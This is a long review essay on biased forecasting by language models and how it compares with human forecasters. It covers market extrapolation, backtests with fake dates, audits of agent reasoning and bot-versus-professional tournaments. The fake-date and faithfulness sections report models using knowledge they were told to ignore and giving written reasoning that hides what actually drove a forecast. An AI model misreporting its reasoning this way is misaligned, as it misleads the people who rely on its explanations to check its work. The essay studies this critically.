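Noise in forecasts also makes b negative, because a forecast that is too high by chance produces both an upward revision and a negative error. If the best forecast is always 0 and someone's forecasts scatter randomly around it, b is −0.5. Fitting a single line to errors and revisions can also hide differences between responses to small and large shocks. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022), which examines sales forecasts, shows that forecasters who use a simple linear rule overreact to large shocks if temporary shocks are occasionally extreme.

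### Series with a known best forecast

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a forecasting game that Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) ran with people. About 207 participants each saw a graph of 40 past values and forecast the next two, over 40 rounds. The series differed in persistence, the share of each value that carries over to the next on average. At a persistence of 0, successive values are unrelated, and at 1 the best forecast is the latest value. People overreacted most to the least persistent series.

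Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same task, but used lists of numbers instead of graphs and asked for the expected changes. Its b rose steadily from −0.456 at a persistence of 0 to −0.260 at a persistence of 1. They conclude that the model reproduces the human pattern.

However, a forecaster could overreact more to less persistent series simply by failing to adjust to the kind of series. Someone who always predicted no change would have a b of −0.5 at a persistence of 0, rising steadily to 0 at a persistence of 1. This does not explain Qwen's b of −0.260 at a persistence of 1, where predicting no change is ideal. The model would get this figure if it added about 40% of the latest change to each forecast, but unbiased forecasts with random errors of about 15 points would also produce it in a series whose typical shock was 20.

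Regressing the forecasts on the latest value avoids much of this ambiguity, since random errors are unrelated to that value. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) used this method to estimate the persistence implied by each model's forecasts. For forecasts one step ahead, the implied persistence was close to the true value for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while smaller models made errors like people's. At longer horizons, the three large models also showed human-like biases.

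Models can also underreact. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an experiment by Kremer and colleagues (2011) on forecasting demand for a product. The ideal forecaster would correct each new forecast by 0% of the last error when demand fluctuated around a fixed level, and by 94% when the level itself kept shifting. GPT-4 corrected by 16% and 33% respectively, and GPT-3.5 by 8% and 21%. Both models overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the unstable one, as Kremer and colleagues expected people to do. In both experiments, the models adjusted too little to the kind of series they were forecasting.

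### Share returns

Extrapolating from a share's recent returns is costly, because returns tend to reverse over short periods. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with people in 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where participants ranked ten shares by their expected return over the next week. GPT-4o received the last 12 weekly returns of each share, without names or dates, and ranked the same ten shares.

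Both the people and GPT-4o gave high ranks to shares that had recently done well, but such shares tended to fall back in the same data, so the ones they favoured tended to do worse the following week. The latest week counted more than ten times as much as the week before in GPT-4o's rankings, and about three times as much in people's.

On one measure of extrapolation, GPT-4o scored 38 and people scored 12, but this probably exaggerates the difference. Each human score is an average of about 12 participants, and averaging people who disagree pulls every stock towards the middle rank, which weakens the measured response to past returns. The participants could also use news and other information that the model lacked. The concentration of weight on the latest week is better evidence of a difference, because averaging should affect the weights on all weeks similarly.

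People reacted almost twice as strongly to a loss in the latest week as to a gain, while GPT-4o reacted more strongly to recent gains. Even if the model learned to extrapolate by reading what people write about shares, it did not copy their behaviour exactly.

Memory of past prices doesn't explain why GPT-4o extrapolated from recent returns. In simulated contests, its response to the latest week's returns was about as strong after the end of its training data (25.6) as before it (23.3). Memory of what happened would also have improved its forecasts. The model also extrapolated when it was given price charts instead of numbers, and when Chen and colleagues relabelled the returns as changes in companies' cash flows.

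Gao and colleagues found the same tendency in Qwen3-32B's forecasts of monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2016 to 2024. When the latest month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher. When the return in the month before that was 10 points higher, the forecast was 1.1 points higher.

People also extrapolate returns for the market as a whole. In surveys studied by Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), investors expected higher returns after the market had risen, and they tended to expect higher returns when standard financial models predicted lower ones. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 months of returns on the S&P 500 and asked whether the market would rise or fall over the next six months. Its forecasts were more optimistic after recent gains, as were those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5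 Pro, although the index's actual six-month returns had no detectable relation to the monthly returns before them.

They then simulated market returns with autocorrelations from −0.9, where low months usually follow high ones, to 0.9, where high months usually follow high ones. GPT-4o's response to the latest month was 5.9 at −0.9, 6.4 at zero and 6.6 at 0.9. Twelve values are too few to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0 from 0.3, but enough to make the difference between −0.9 and 0.9 obvious. Because its response hardly changed, GPT-4o over-extrapolated most in the least persistent series. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) similarly found that professional forecasters overreacted more to economic news when the series was less persistent.

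### Ranges and charts

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for a share and asked for the expected return next month and a range with an 80% chance of containing it. In 485 usable answers, the range contained the actual return 69.3% of the time. Ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained it 78.0% of the time. Both figures are based on the same outcomes, so unusual months are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

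The finance chiefs described earlier did much worse, with only 36% of returns inside their 80% ranges. But they were forecasting the whole market and were not given a table of past returns, and people do better when they have such data. GPT-4o had a clearer advantage when asked for more confidence, from 60% up to 98%. It widened its ranges appropriately, whereas people widen theirs too little, though its widest ranges were still too narrow.

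GPT-4o was also too optimistic about the average. On average, it forecast a return of 2.0% for the next month, while the past returns it was given averaged 1.38% and the actual returns averaged 1.12%. Fewer than 1% of its forecasts were negative. Despite this optimism, more of the actual returns were above its forecast ranges (19.3%) than below them (11.4%). The model set its upper limits too low because it didn't allow enough for the very large gains that individual shares occasionally make. Correcting its optimism only by lowering its forecasts would therefore make the upper limits less accurate.

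GPT-4o's optimism depended on how the data were presented. Its forecasts were above the historical average when it was given bar charts of monthly returns, but below it when it was given line charts of the same share's price. The difference between the two formats was 1.76 percentage points a month, nearly three times the optimism measured when the data were given as numbers. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2019) found the opposite effect in people, who were less optimistic with return charts than with price charts. People also gave higher forecasts when asked for a return instead of a price, but this change in wording had little effect on GPT-4o.

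### Live forecasts of the economy

Economic statistics appear weeks or months after the period they describe, so economists estimate them in advance, a practice called nowcasting. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 American economic figures every hour until the official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to May 2026.

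The study compared the models' forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. Its score gives more weight to figures that have historically moved share prices when they differed from forecasts. GPT-5 tied with the economists, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models did somewhat worse. The models were better than the consensus on production and housing and worse on spending and prices. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall against the consensus.

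A later test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in July and August 2026, gives some evidence of bias. The official figures differed from the consensus by an average of 0.62 times each figure's usual surprise, while the model's estimates differed from it by 0.97 times. Part of every surprise is unpredictable, so a good forecaster's departures from the consensus should be smaller than the surprises, but the model's were much larger.

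This could be overreaction to news, but random errors in the estimates would have the same effect. The model's departures were in the right direction only 38% of the time. But sixteen mostly monthly figures over two months give about 30 releases, so a model that is right half the time could easily get this result by chance.

A large revision can also be correct. GPT-5's estimate of American inflation in March 2026 stayed around 2.7% until 8 April, jumped to about 3% within hours, and then remained close to the official figure, which was released two days later. Zhao and colleagues link the jump to a report of falling petrol stocks and to minutes in which the Federal Reserve warned about inflation.

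### Fake date tests

Economists also backtest models on past decades, often only by telling the model to ignore anything after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev (*Fake Date Tests*, 2026) devised a way to check whether this instruction works.

In one example, the prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005 and states that the Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, economic growth 3.6% and inflation 3.5%. It instructs the model to forecast the interest rate a year later using no knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures. A second prompt changes only the date, to February 2030. If the model uses only the stated figures and its knowledge up to May 2002, the date should not affect its forecast. The three-year gap is meant to exclude what a forecaster in 2005 would have known about current events.

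Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts with each version for 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025. They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on interest rates, inflation and growth. All three failed for all three variables, and the differences were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

Two dates with similar figures show that the models also used what they had learned about each period. In November 2008, inflation was 3.7%, growth 0.8% and the interest rate 1%. With the true date, all three models treated these figures as a sign of recession and made lower forecasts than with the fake date, when they gave more weight to inflation. In May 2021, inflation was 4.2%, growth 0.4% and the interest rate 0%. Here the true date raised their growth forecasts, because the models associated it with the recovery from the pandemic.

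The written explanations often did not reveal this. Kimi-K2 openly mentioned events it was supposed to ignore, but DeepSeek-V3.1 usually gave plausible economic reasons for expecting a recession in 2008. When the same figures were dated 2030, it did not predict a recession.

A second test moves the cutoff to the forecast date, so the model may use everything known at the time. The models failed this test too, but the failure is harder to interpret. Someone forecasting in November 2008 would have known about the banking crisis, so it is legitimate for a model to use that knowledge. Using it still makes a backtest misleading, because a model forecasting next year will not have learned such background in training. In at least one case, a model also used information from after the forecast date. Qwen3 mentioned the fall in oil prices later in 2008 when forecasting inflation as of August that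 year.

A model could also fail because it reacts to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff in August 2025, after which the models knew nothing, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. Most forecasts changed little, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. When they compared the same months to remove the seasonal effect, large differences between true and fake dates remained.

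The tests can show that memory is affecting a backtest, but they don't measure how much skill the model would have without it. They also suggest that backtests hide a model's habit of extrapolating trends where it would do the most harm. At a turning point such as late 2008, a model that remembers the recession will forecast one, even if it would have followed the trend in a live forecast.

### When something will happen

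Wu and colleagues asked whether scientific results would appear, and also asked six models to predict the month. One question described two experimental drugs that strengthen the effect of morphine in mice. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029, but the result appeared in December 2025. For results that appeared after their knowledge cutoffs, all six models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 5 months (LLaMA 3.3) to 36 months (GPT-4o).

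Some of this lateness comes from the choice of questions. The test includes only results that had appeared by March 2026, which leaves out the slower ones. Suppose a result is equally likely to appear in any month of the next four years, so a sensible forecast is two years from now. If the test includes only results from the first two years, they will have taken one year on average, and the forecast will seem a year late. One question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of them predicted.

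The selection can't explain the difference between GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, because they answered the same questions and their training data end within two months of each other, in late 2023. Their average errors differ by 31 months, so at least one of them must be badly biased.

Many of the models' answers also cluster on a few dates. LLaMA 3.3's are mostly around mid-2025, which happens to fall within the period the test covers. This helped it get the best score of the six models, 0.50 on a scale where the exact month scores 1 and an answer a year off scores 0.30. Answering every question with the average publication date, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.58, so a model can score fairly well here without distinguishing early results from late ones.

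The clusters suggest that a model starts from a default date and adjusts it too little for the question, much as GPT-4o responded to every simulated market in nearly the same way. Letting the models search for material from before their cutoffs made little difference. GPT-5.4's score on later results rose from 0.24 to 0.31, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.27 to 0.28. The default presumably comes from training, although Wu and colleagues did not test this. It can't depend only on when the training data end, or GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 would have given similar dates.

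## Expert reviews of the models' written reasoning

Scores and experiments can show which way a model errs, but usually not why. A forecasting agent leaves a record of its searches, the pages it read and its argument for its final forecast. Some researchers have had experienced forecasters read these records to find the mistakes.

The most detailed review comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested agents on BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages, so they could not see later news. The most accurate agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 without advice on how to forecast and had a Brier score of 0.131.

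Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of its forecasts, roughly the worst 5% by score plus the 5% that did worst relative to a more accurate system FutureSearch had built. To exclude one-off slips, the researchers kept only errors that recurred in a second run. The experts considered most of the 130 to be good forecasts despite their scores, and found significant reasoning errors in 24, or 1.7% of the whole benchmark.

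Some errors concerned forecasting itself. The agent judged an event by its most extreme version, kept to a base rate after circumstances had changed, or reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one. In other cases it misjudged people, taking leaders' statements as commitments or overlooking their incentives. The paper and FutureSearch's blog posts discuss 12 misses, some of which have two explanations because the posts differ.

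| Event, by the end of 2025 | Forecast | Happened? | FutureSearch's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million ballots in New York's mayoral election | 25% | yes | retreat from own analysis; outdated pattern |
| UN Security Council resolution on a Gaza ceasefire | 8% | yes | retreat from own analysis |
| Confirmed contact between the US and Venezuela | 10% | yes | retreat from own analysis; statement taken literally |
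| New national strike by Nigerian lecturers | 72% | no | statement taken literally |
| Direct talks between Israel and Lebanon | 3% | yes | statement taken literally; extreme version |
| US air or drone strike in Venezuela | 15% | yes | extreme version |
| Nuclear inspection in Iran outside Bushehr | 7% | yes | extreme version |
| New EU act on Iran nuclear sanctions | 95% | no | outdated pattern |
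| Argentine peso down at least 8% | 85% | no | retreat from own analysis; outdated pattern |
| Brazilian chamber passes a recycling and reuse bill | 30% | yes | missed motive |
| US road safety grants announced | 25% | yes | missed motive |
| Federal lawsuit against California's mask law | 25% | yes | missed motive |

### The New York turnout forecast

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes the calculation behind the first forecast in the table. The primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots, and past general elections had drawn 1.22 times as many as the primaries before them, which gives an estimate of 1.34 million votes. The agent called this ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance that turnout would pass 1.3 million, but more than 2 million people voted.

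FutureSearch concludes that the agent backed away from an answer it had correctly worked out. But an unstable ratio alone can't justify a forecast of 25%. If estimates like this are typically off by 10% in either direction, the chance of passing the threshold is about 62%, and if they are off by 30%, it is still about 54%. More uncertainty moves the forecast towards 50% but not below it, so something else must have lowered it. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* suggests that the agent anchored on the fact that no mayoral election since 2001 had reached 1.3 million ballots.

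The agent was also right to distrust the ratio. Turnout was about twice that of the primary, partly because an independent candidate was appealing to people who couldn't vote in the closed primary. The calculated figure was on the correct side of the threshold but about 40% below the actual one.

Card play offers better evidence that models retreat from their own conclusions, because researchers can calculate the right move and count every decision, not just the failures. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Claude Haiku often restated a betting rule correctly and then broke it, for example by declining to raise because its hand seemed marginal. It misapplied the rule in 13.9% of decisions. An instruction halved that rate, but 96% of the remaining errors were too cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely made this mistake, so not all models share the tendency. People show a related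 tendency, which psychologists call conservatism, to revise their beliefs in the right direction but too little.

### Statements and motives

The Nigerian lecturers' union had begun a two-week warning strike just before the question opened, so only a new strike would count. According to FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word*, the agent's main evidence was the union president's warning that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December. FutureSearch's more accurate system had forecast 30%, citing progress on five of the union's seven demands and the union's habit of giving the government a few weeks' grace.

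Liptay and colleagues fault the agent for dropping a qualification from its final argument. The president had also said that the union would meet to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. But he said "when" rather than "whether", so a reader who did not know the outcome could have taken this as another threat. FutureSearch describes such cases as a rare instance where people are clearly better than AI, but the audit included no human forecasts of the same questions.

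The Brazilian bill had stalled for over a year. It passed on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil hosted the UN climate summit, where the government wanted to show new environmental laws. FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* points out that none of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit. But the second run learned of the summit and still forecast only 35%, so the missing search explains little of the error. The agent gave too much weight to the bill's past delays even when it knew about the summit. People make a loosely similar mistake when they attribute behaviour to character and overlook the pressures of the situation.

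Some of the motives seem obvious only in hindsight. FutureSearch attributes the slow processing of American road safety grants to a plan to save them for one large announcement in December. If no announcement had come, slow processing would have seemed a sufficient explanation.

### Extreme versions and outdated patterns

When asked whether the US would carry out any air or drone strike in Venezuela, the agent listed the country's air defences and the shortage of troops for an invasion. The CIA later hit an empty dock there with a drone. On Iran, the agent argued that inspectors would not get into the bombed enrichment sites, but the question also covered about thirteen undamaged facilities, and inspectors had been visiting some of them since August.

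FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes an agent that correctly judged the worst version of an event unlikely, then gave the same low probability to the milder versions. The paper compares this to people who expect the worst, but the error more closely resembles the effect described by support theory, in which people give an event a lower probability when nobody names its parts.

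In its forecast on EU sanctions, the Opus agent relied too heavily on the base rate. The EU had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September, and both runs gave a 95% probability to another amendment by the end of the year. But the September package was comprehensive and timed for a deadline in mid-October, and little reason for further action remained. The agent noted this possibility but dismissed it as contrary to the pattern. People more often make the opposite mistake and neglect base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected them about as often as people did, but correcting for this neglect could make the Opus agent's error worse.

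### Reading the news

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) examined how news changes models' reasoning. It gave four models 150 questions, both without news and with up to ten news excerpts, and described three kinds of error. The first is recency bias, which means giving too much weight to the latest news. One model rightly doubted that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025, then changed its answer to yes after reading about record highs. The second is treating a rumour as a decision. After reading headlines about a likely rise, a model switched from no to yes on whether tariffs on China would exceed 150%. The third is misreading an abbreviation. A model took a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, to be about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which dominated the search results.

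Despite these examples, accuracy averaged over all models and subjects was nearly the same with news (62%) as without it (64%). On finance questions, the subject of the recency example, accuracy rose from 47% to 59% with news, while on entertainment questions it fell from 63% to 49%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so some of these changes may be chance. Investors' tendency to extrapolate recent returns is a clear human counterpart to recency bias.

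Newer models don't always favour the latest news. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. In one case, several models trusted a launch date from social media over a newer official statement, apparently because the date was more specific. In another, a model applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin. The models also followed human forecasters' published estimates of a film's opening box office, all of which were too high.

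Wang and colleagues also found that, on average across the models, searching moved forecasts from worse than a constant 50% forecast to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11.

### Failure to update

A forecaster can also give new evidence too little weight. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time, while agents revised their answers to 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister. At the end, the answer GPT 5.5 rated most likely was right on 24.8% of the questions. When asked about each question separately, one day before it resolved, the model was right on 31.2%. It had therefore missed or underused news that was available during the simulation. This may be because it had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions, rather than because it was reluctant to revise.

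A second experiment tests the effect of earlier forecasts more directly by starting every agent with the poor forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. Most agents then improved, but none reached the score for making no forecasts, which they had beaten when they started with their own forecasts. They received their scores as questions resolved, so they had evidence that the inherited forecasts were bad. The result resembles anchoring in people, and also the behavior of the finance chiefs who widen their ranges too little after the market lands outside them.

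The agents' own notes had mixed effects. Goel and colleagues saw models treat earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. But all three models tested without notes did worse than with them. When a search returned weak or old evidence, notes often helped an agent keep a sensible forecast rather than overreact.

### What a review of failures can show

A review of the worst forecasts will always include some that were only unlucky. Running the agent again doesn't identify them, because both runs are scored against the same outcome. If relying on an established pattern works 19 times in 20, reviewers of failures will see only the one time it fails. Liptay and colleagues did not have the experts review the successful forecasts, so the audit can't show how often the same reasoning leads to a good forecast.

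Nine of the 12 misses in the table are events that happened after the agent had called them unlikely. This doesn't by itself show a bias toward no, because a well-calibrated forecaster would produce the same imbalance if most questions resolved no. For example, if it gave 800 events a 10% chance and 200 events a 90% chance, about 80 of the unlikely events would happen and about 20 of the likely ones would not. Poor calibration accounted for only 0.005 of the agent's Brier score of 0.131, so its systematic errors must have been small or rare, or have offset each other.

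Comparison with the more accurate system reduces the problem of hindsight, because that system did not know the outcomes either. It gave the Nigerian strike a 30% chance, which shows that a lower forecast was possible at the time. But the researchers chose questions on which it scored much better, so their choice depended on the outcomes. Its Brier score was better by 0.43 on the strike and 0.40 on the Brazilian bill, compared with 0.011 on average. If its advantage on the chosen 5% of questions averaged even 0.25, those questions would account for more than its entire average advantage, and the Opus agent would have forecast the rest better.

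The explanations are also uncertain. Four of the 12 misses have two explanations, and FutureSearch lists the 85% forecast for the peso as an example of underconfidence, although that forecast was too confident.

### Whether the reasoning explains the forecast

Reviewers also have to assume that the written reasoning reflects what produced the forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters by removing one news article at a time from its prompt. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt. The true share of shifts that the reasoning doesn't reflect may be lower, because some shifts could be due to chance and a comparison of overall wording can miss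 a change in one important sentence.

The reasoning was more informative about the influence of false evidence. When Sarfati and colleagues added an invented article to each of 489 questions, the model followed the article and cited it on 81% of them, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

They also had a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, and its confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Both models received their articles in the prompt, whereas the Opus agent did its own searches over several rounds, so its explanations may be either more faithful than theirs or less faithful.

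If the Opus agent works in a similar way, its 25% forecast for New York may have come from the low turnout in past elections, and it may have added the remark about the unstable ratio afterwards as a justification. Rerunning the agent without the old turnout figures would show whether they caused the low forecast, which can't be determined from the record alone.

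## People and models forecasting the same events

Comparing a model's errors in one study with people's errors in another can mislead, because the model and the people usually answered different questions, often decades apart. It is better to have both forecast the same events before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus has run such contests since 2024. Each season, ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), chosen for their records on the site, answer about 100 questions. Bots, which are programs that research and forecast questions using one or more language models, also answer these questions in a tournament of their own, without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

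Metaculus then combines the Pros into one team and the best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. On yes/no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts the average score into a typical difference in probability.

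| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower than the Pros' |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
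| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The first five scores come from Metaculus and the last from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The Pros clearly won three of the first four seasons but did not clearly win either season in 2026. The summer score is the closest yet, but it is less precise than the spring one. Its interval, calculated here from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, includes a lead of about six points for either team.

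Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, they would have taken nine of the top ten places in a joint ranking, and in summer they took six, including the top four. The gap between the teams is smaller than the gap between individuals, perhaps because the Pros can read each other's forecasts and comments. Each Pro's forecast already draws on what the others know, so combining the Pros' forecasts adds less than combining those of bots that worked separately.

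The other regular comparison is ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would often differ by that much by chance. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

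However, ForecastBench does not compare forecasts of the same events. The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, and the latest models have not answered any of the same questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions, which lets it rank people and models but not check whether they go wrong on the same events.

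The models may also be copying people on the questions from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection to the parity finding, citing a correlation of 0.994 for GPT-4.5. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that stays close to the price takes on whatever biases the traders have, so any resemblance between its errors and theirs is little evidence of the model's own biases.

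### Equal scores with different errors

As with Brier scores, forecasters with opposite biases can tie on Metaculus's scale. If some events happen 75% of the time, and the Pros give each one 80% while the bots give each one 70%, the Pros score 13 points higher than the bots on each event that happens and 41 points lower on each one that doesn't. The average difference is almost zero.

In the spring 2026 results, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This could be because the Pros made more extreme forecasts, or because the bots found something the Pros had missed on a handful of questions. The bots scored −2.5 on yes/no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numerical questions, but these samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

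The first two seasons, in 2024, allow a more direct comparison of calibration. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* groups the questions into fifths by forecast probability. In the Pros' highest fifth, the typical forecast was 83%, and 72% of the events happened. In their lowest fifth, the typical forecast was 2%, and none of the events happened. In one of the bot team's fifths, the typical forecast was 29%, and 12% of the events happened. Each fifth contains only about 23 questions, so the Pros' 11-point gap could easily be chance, and the bots' 17-point gap is not far beyond what chance would produce.

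Metaculus's report on that season calls the bots' error a positive bias, or yes-bias in the terms used here, while its report on the next season says that the bots had appeared underconfident. A forecast of 29% for events that happen 12% of the time fits both descriptions, because it is too high and also too close to 50%. The two descriptions differ for forecasts above 50%, which a yes-bias makes too high and underconfidence makes too low. The bots' calibration curve was noticeably below the line of perfect calibration, which points to a yes-bias. So do the five questions on which the bots did worst relative to the Pros, where they gave every event a probability between 70% and 75% and none happened. But these five are weaker evidence because they were selected as the worst cases.

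The bots also stayed closer to 50% than the Pros, who were willing to go below 2% or above 90%. This alone is not a bias, because a forecaster who knows less should give less extreme probabilities, and the bots were less able to tell which events would happen. In the first season, the Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 21 points for the bots.

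The fourth quarter of 2024 shows the distinction more clearly, because both sides appeared well calibrated. That season's "team" was a single bot, built by the software engineer Phil Godzin. Its lowest fifth of forecasts averaged 7% and its highest 76%, compared with 2% and 87% for the Pros. The gap between events that happened and events that didn't was 26 points for the bot and 44 for the Pros. For a calibrated forecaster, this gap has a fixed relation to how widely the forecasts are spread:

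gap = variance of the forecasts / (r × (1 − r))

where r is the share of events that happen. With about a third of the questions resolving yes, a calibrated forecaster with a 44-point gap must have forecasts with a standard deviation of 31 points, and one with a 26-point gap must have a standard deviation of 24. Given what it knew, the bot was right to be more cautious. Pushing its forecasts outwards to match the Pros' would have made it overconfident.

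The bot's good calibration may be partly due to how Godzin built it. Godzin told its models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve yes. The program also discarded the two most extreme of eight forecasts before averaging the rest. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were well calibrated without this help.

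One question from that season shows that a bad forecast can score well. The bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, apparently because it put the company's value at $1.2 trillion. The Pros knew the actual value was $3.6 trillion and gave Nvidia a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot outscored them by a wide margin.

### Adding up the parts

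Metaculus also tested both groups for the kind of inconsistency that OptimismBench found in models. It asked for the probabilities that the total value of all cryptocurrencies on a given date would be above $1.5 trillion, above $2 trillion, and between the two. The last two probabilities should add up to the first. On questions of this type, the Pros' sums were 1.02 times the correct total and the bot team's were 1.24 times. If both had given the whole event 50%, the parts would have added up to 51% for the Pros and 62% for the bot team. Most individual bots did considerably worse than their team.

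Cho and Koshiyama had no human answers to compare with their models' contradictory ones. This test includes some, though they come from exceptional people. Each of the Pros was consistent, but in the experiments behind support theory, ordinary people's probabilities rose when an event was split into parts, as the 2024 bots' did. This error is common in people, though expert forecasters have learned to avoid it.

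Bots remained at a disadvantage on multiple-choice questions even when their probabilities had to sum to 100%. In 2024, Metaculus split these questions into separate yes/no questions, and the bots' answers often summed to more than 150%. From 2025, it asked for all the options together, in a format that made the probabilities sum to 100%. The bots still scored −37.5 on 24 multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, compared with −9.8 on yes/no questions, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. They were evidently also worse at dividing probability between the options.

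Evidence about overconfidence in the 2026 bots is mostly informal. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville says he thinks AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability, and adds that people have these problems too. He sees many such forecasts through his work with Preseen, a company whose bots finished second and fifth in the spring tournament, but he gives no measurements.

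### Errors that models share

Consulting several models is little better than consulting one if they all make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined how far models share their errors, whether people make the same errors, and whether people's forecasts moved towards the models' after the release of ChatGPT.

The first study used 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. In 2025, Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of each question and asked for a single probability. The models had no news and did not write out their reasoning. Their Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, much worse than the 0.084 of the Metaculus crowd, which had access to current news.

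All three models leaned towards yes. Their average forecasts were too high by 12 points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. If the questions are independent, chance would typically produce a lean of less than 2 points. Underconfidence can't explain the whole lean, because it has no effect on forecasts of exactly 50%, and events to which the models gave about 50% happened less than half the time. The lean may have a simpler cause than optimism, since about two-thirds of Metaculus questions resolve no, and a model that has neither news nor that figure may start from a higher probability of yes. Godzin's bot had the figure and showed no obvious lean.

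Spiro's main finding is that the models' errors were highly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.77 (0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini). Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise" and calculates that together they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the usual formula gives 1.2.

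This conclusion does not follow from the correlation, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. If two people answer 50% to every question, then on each question both are wrong by 50 points in the same direction. Their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither has expressed any view about any event.

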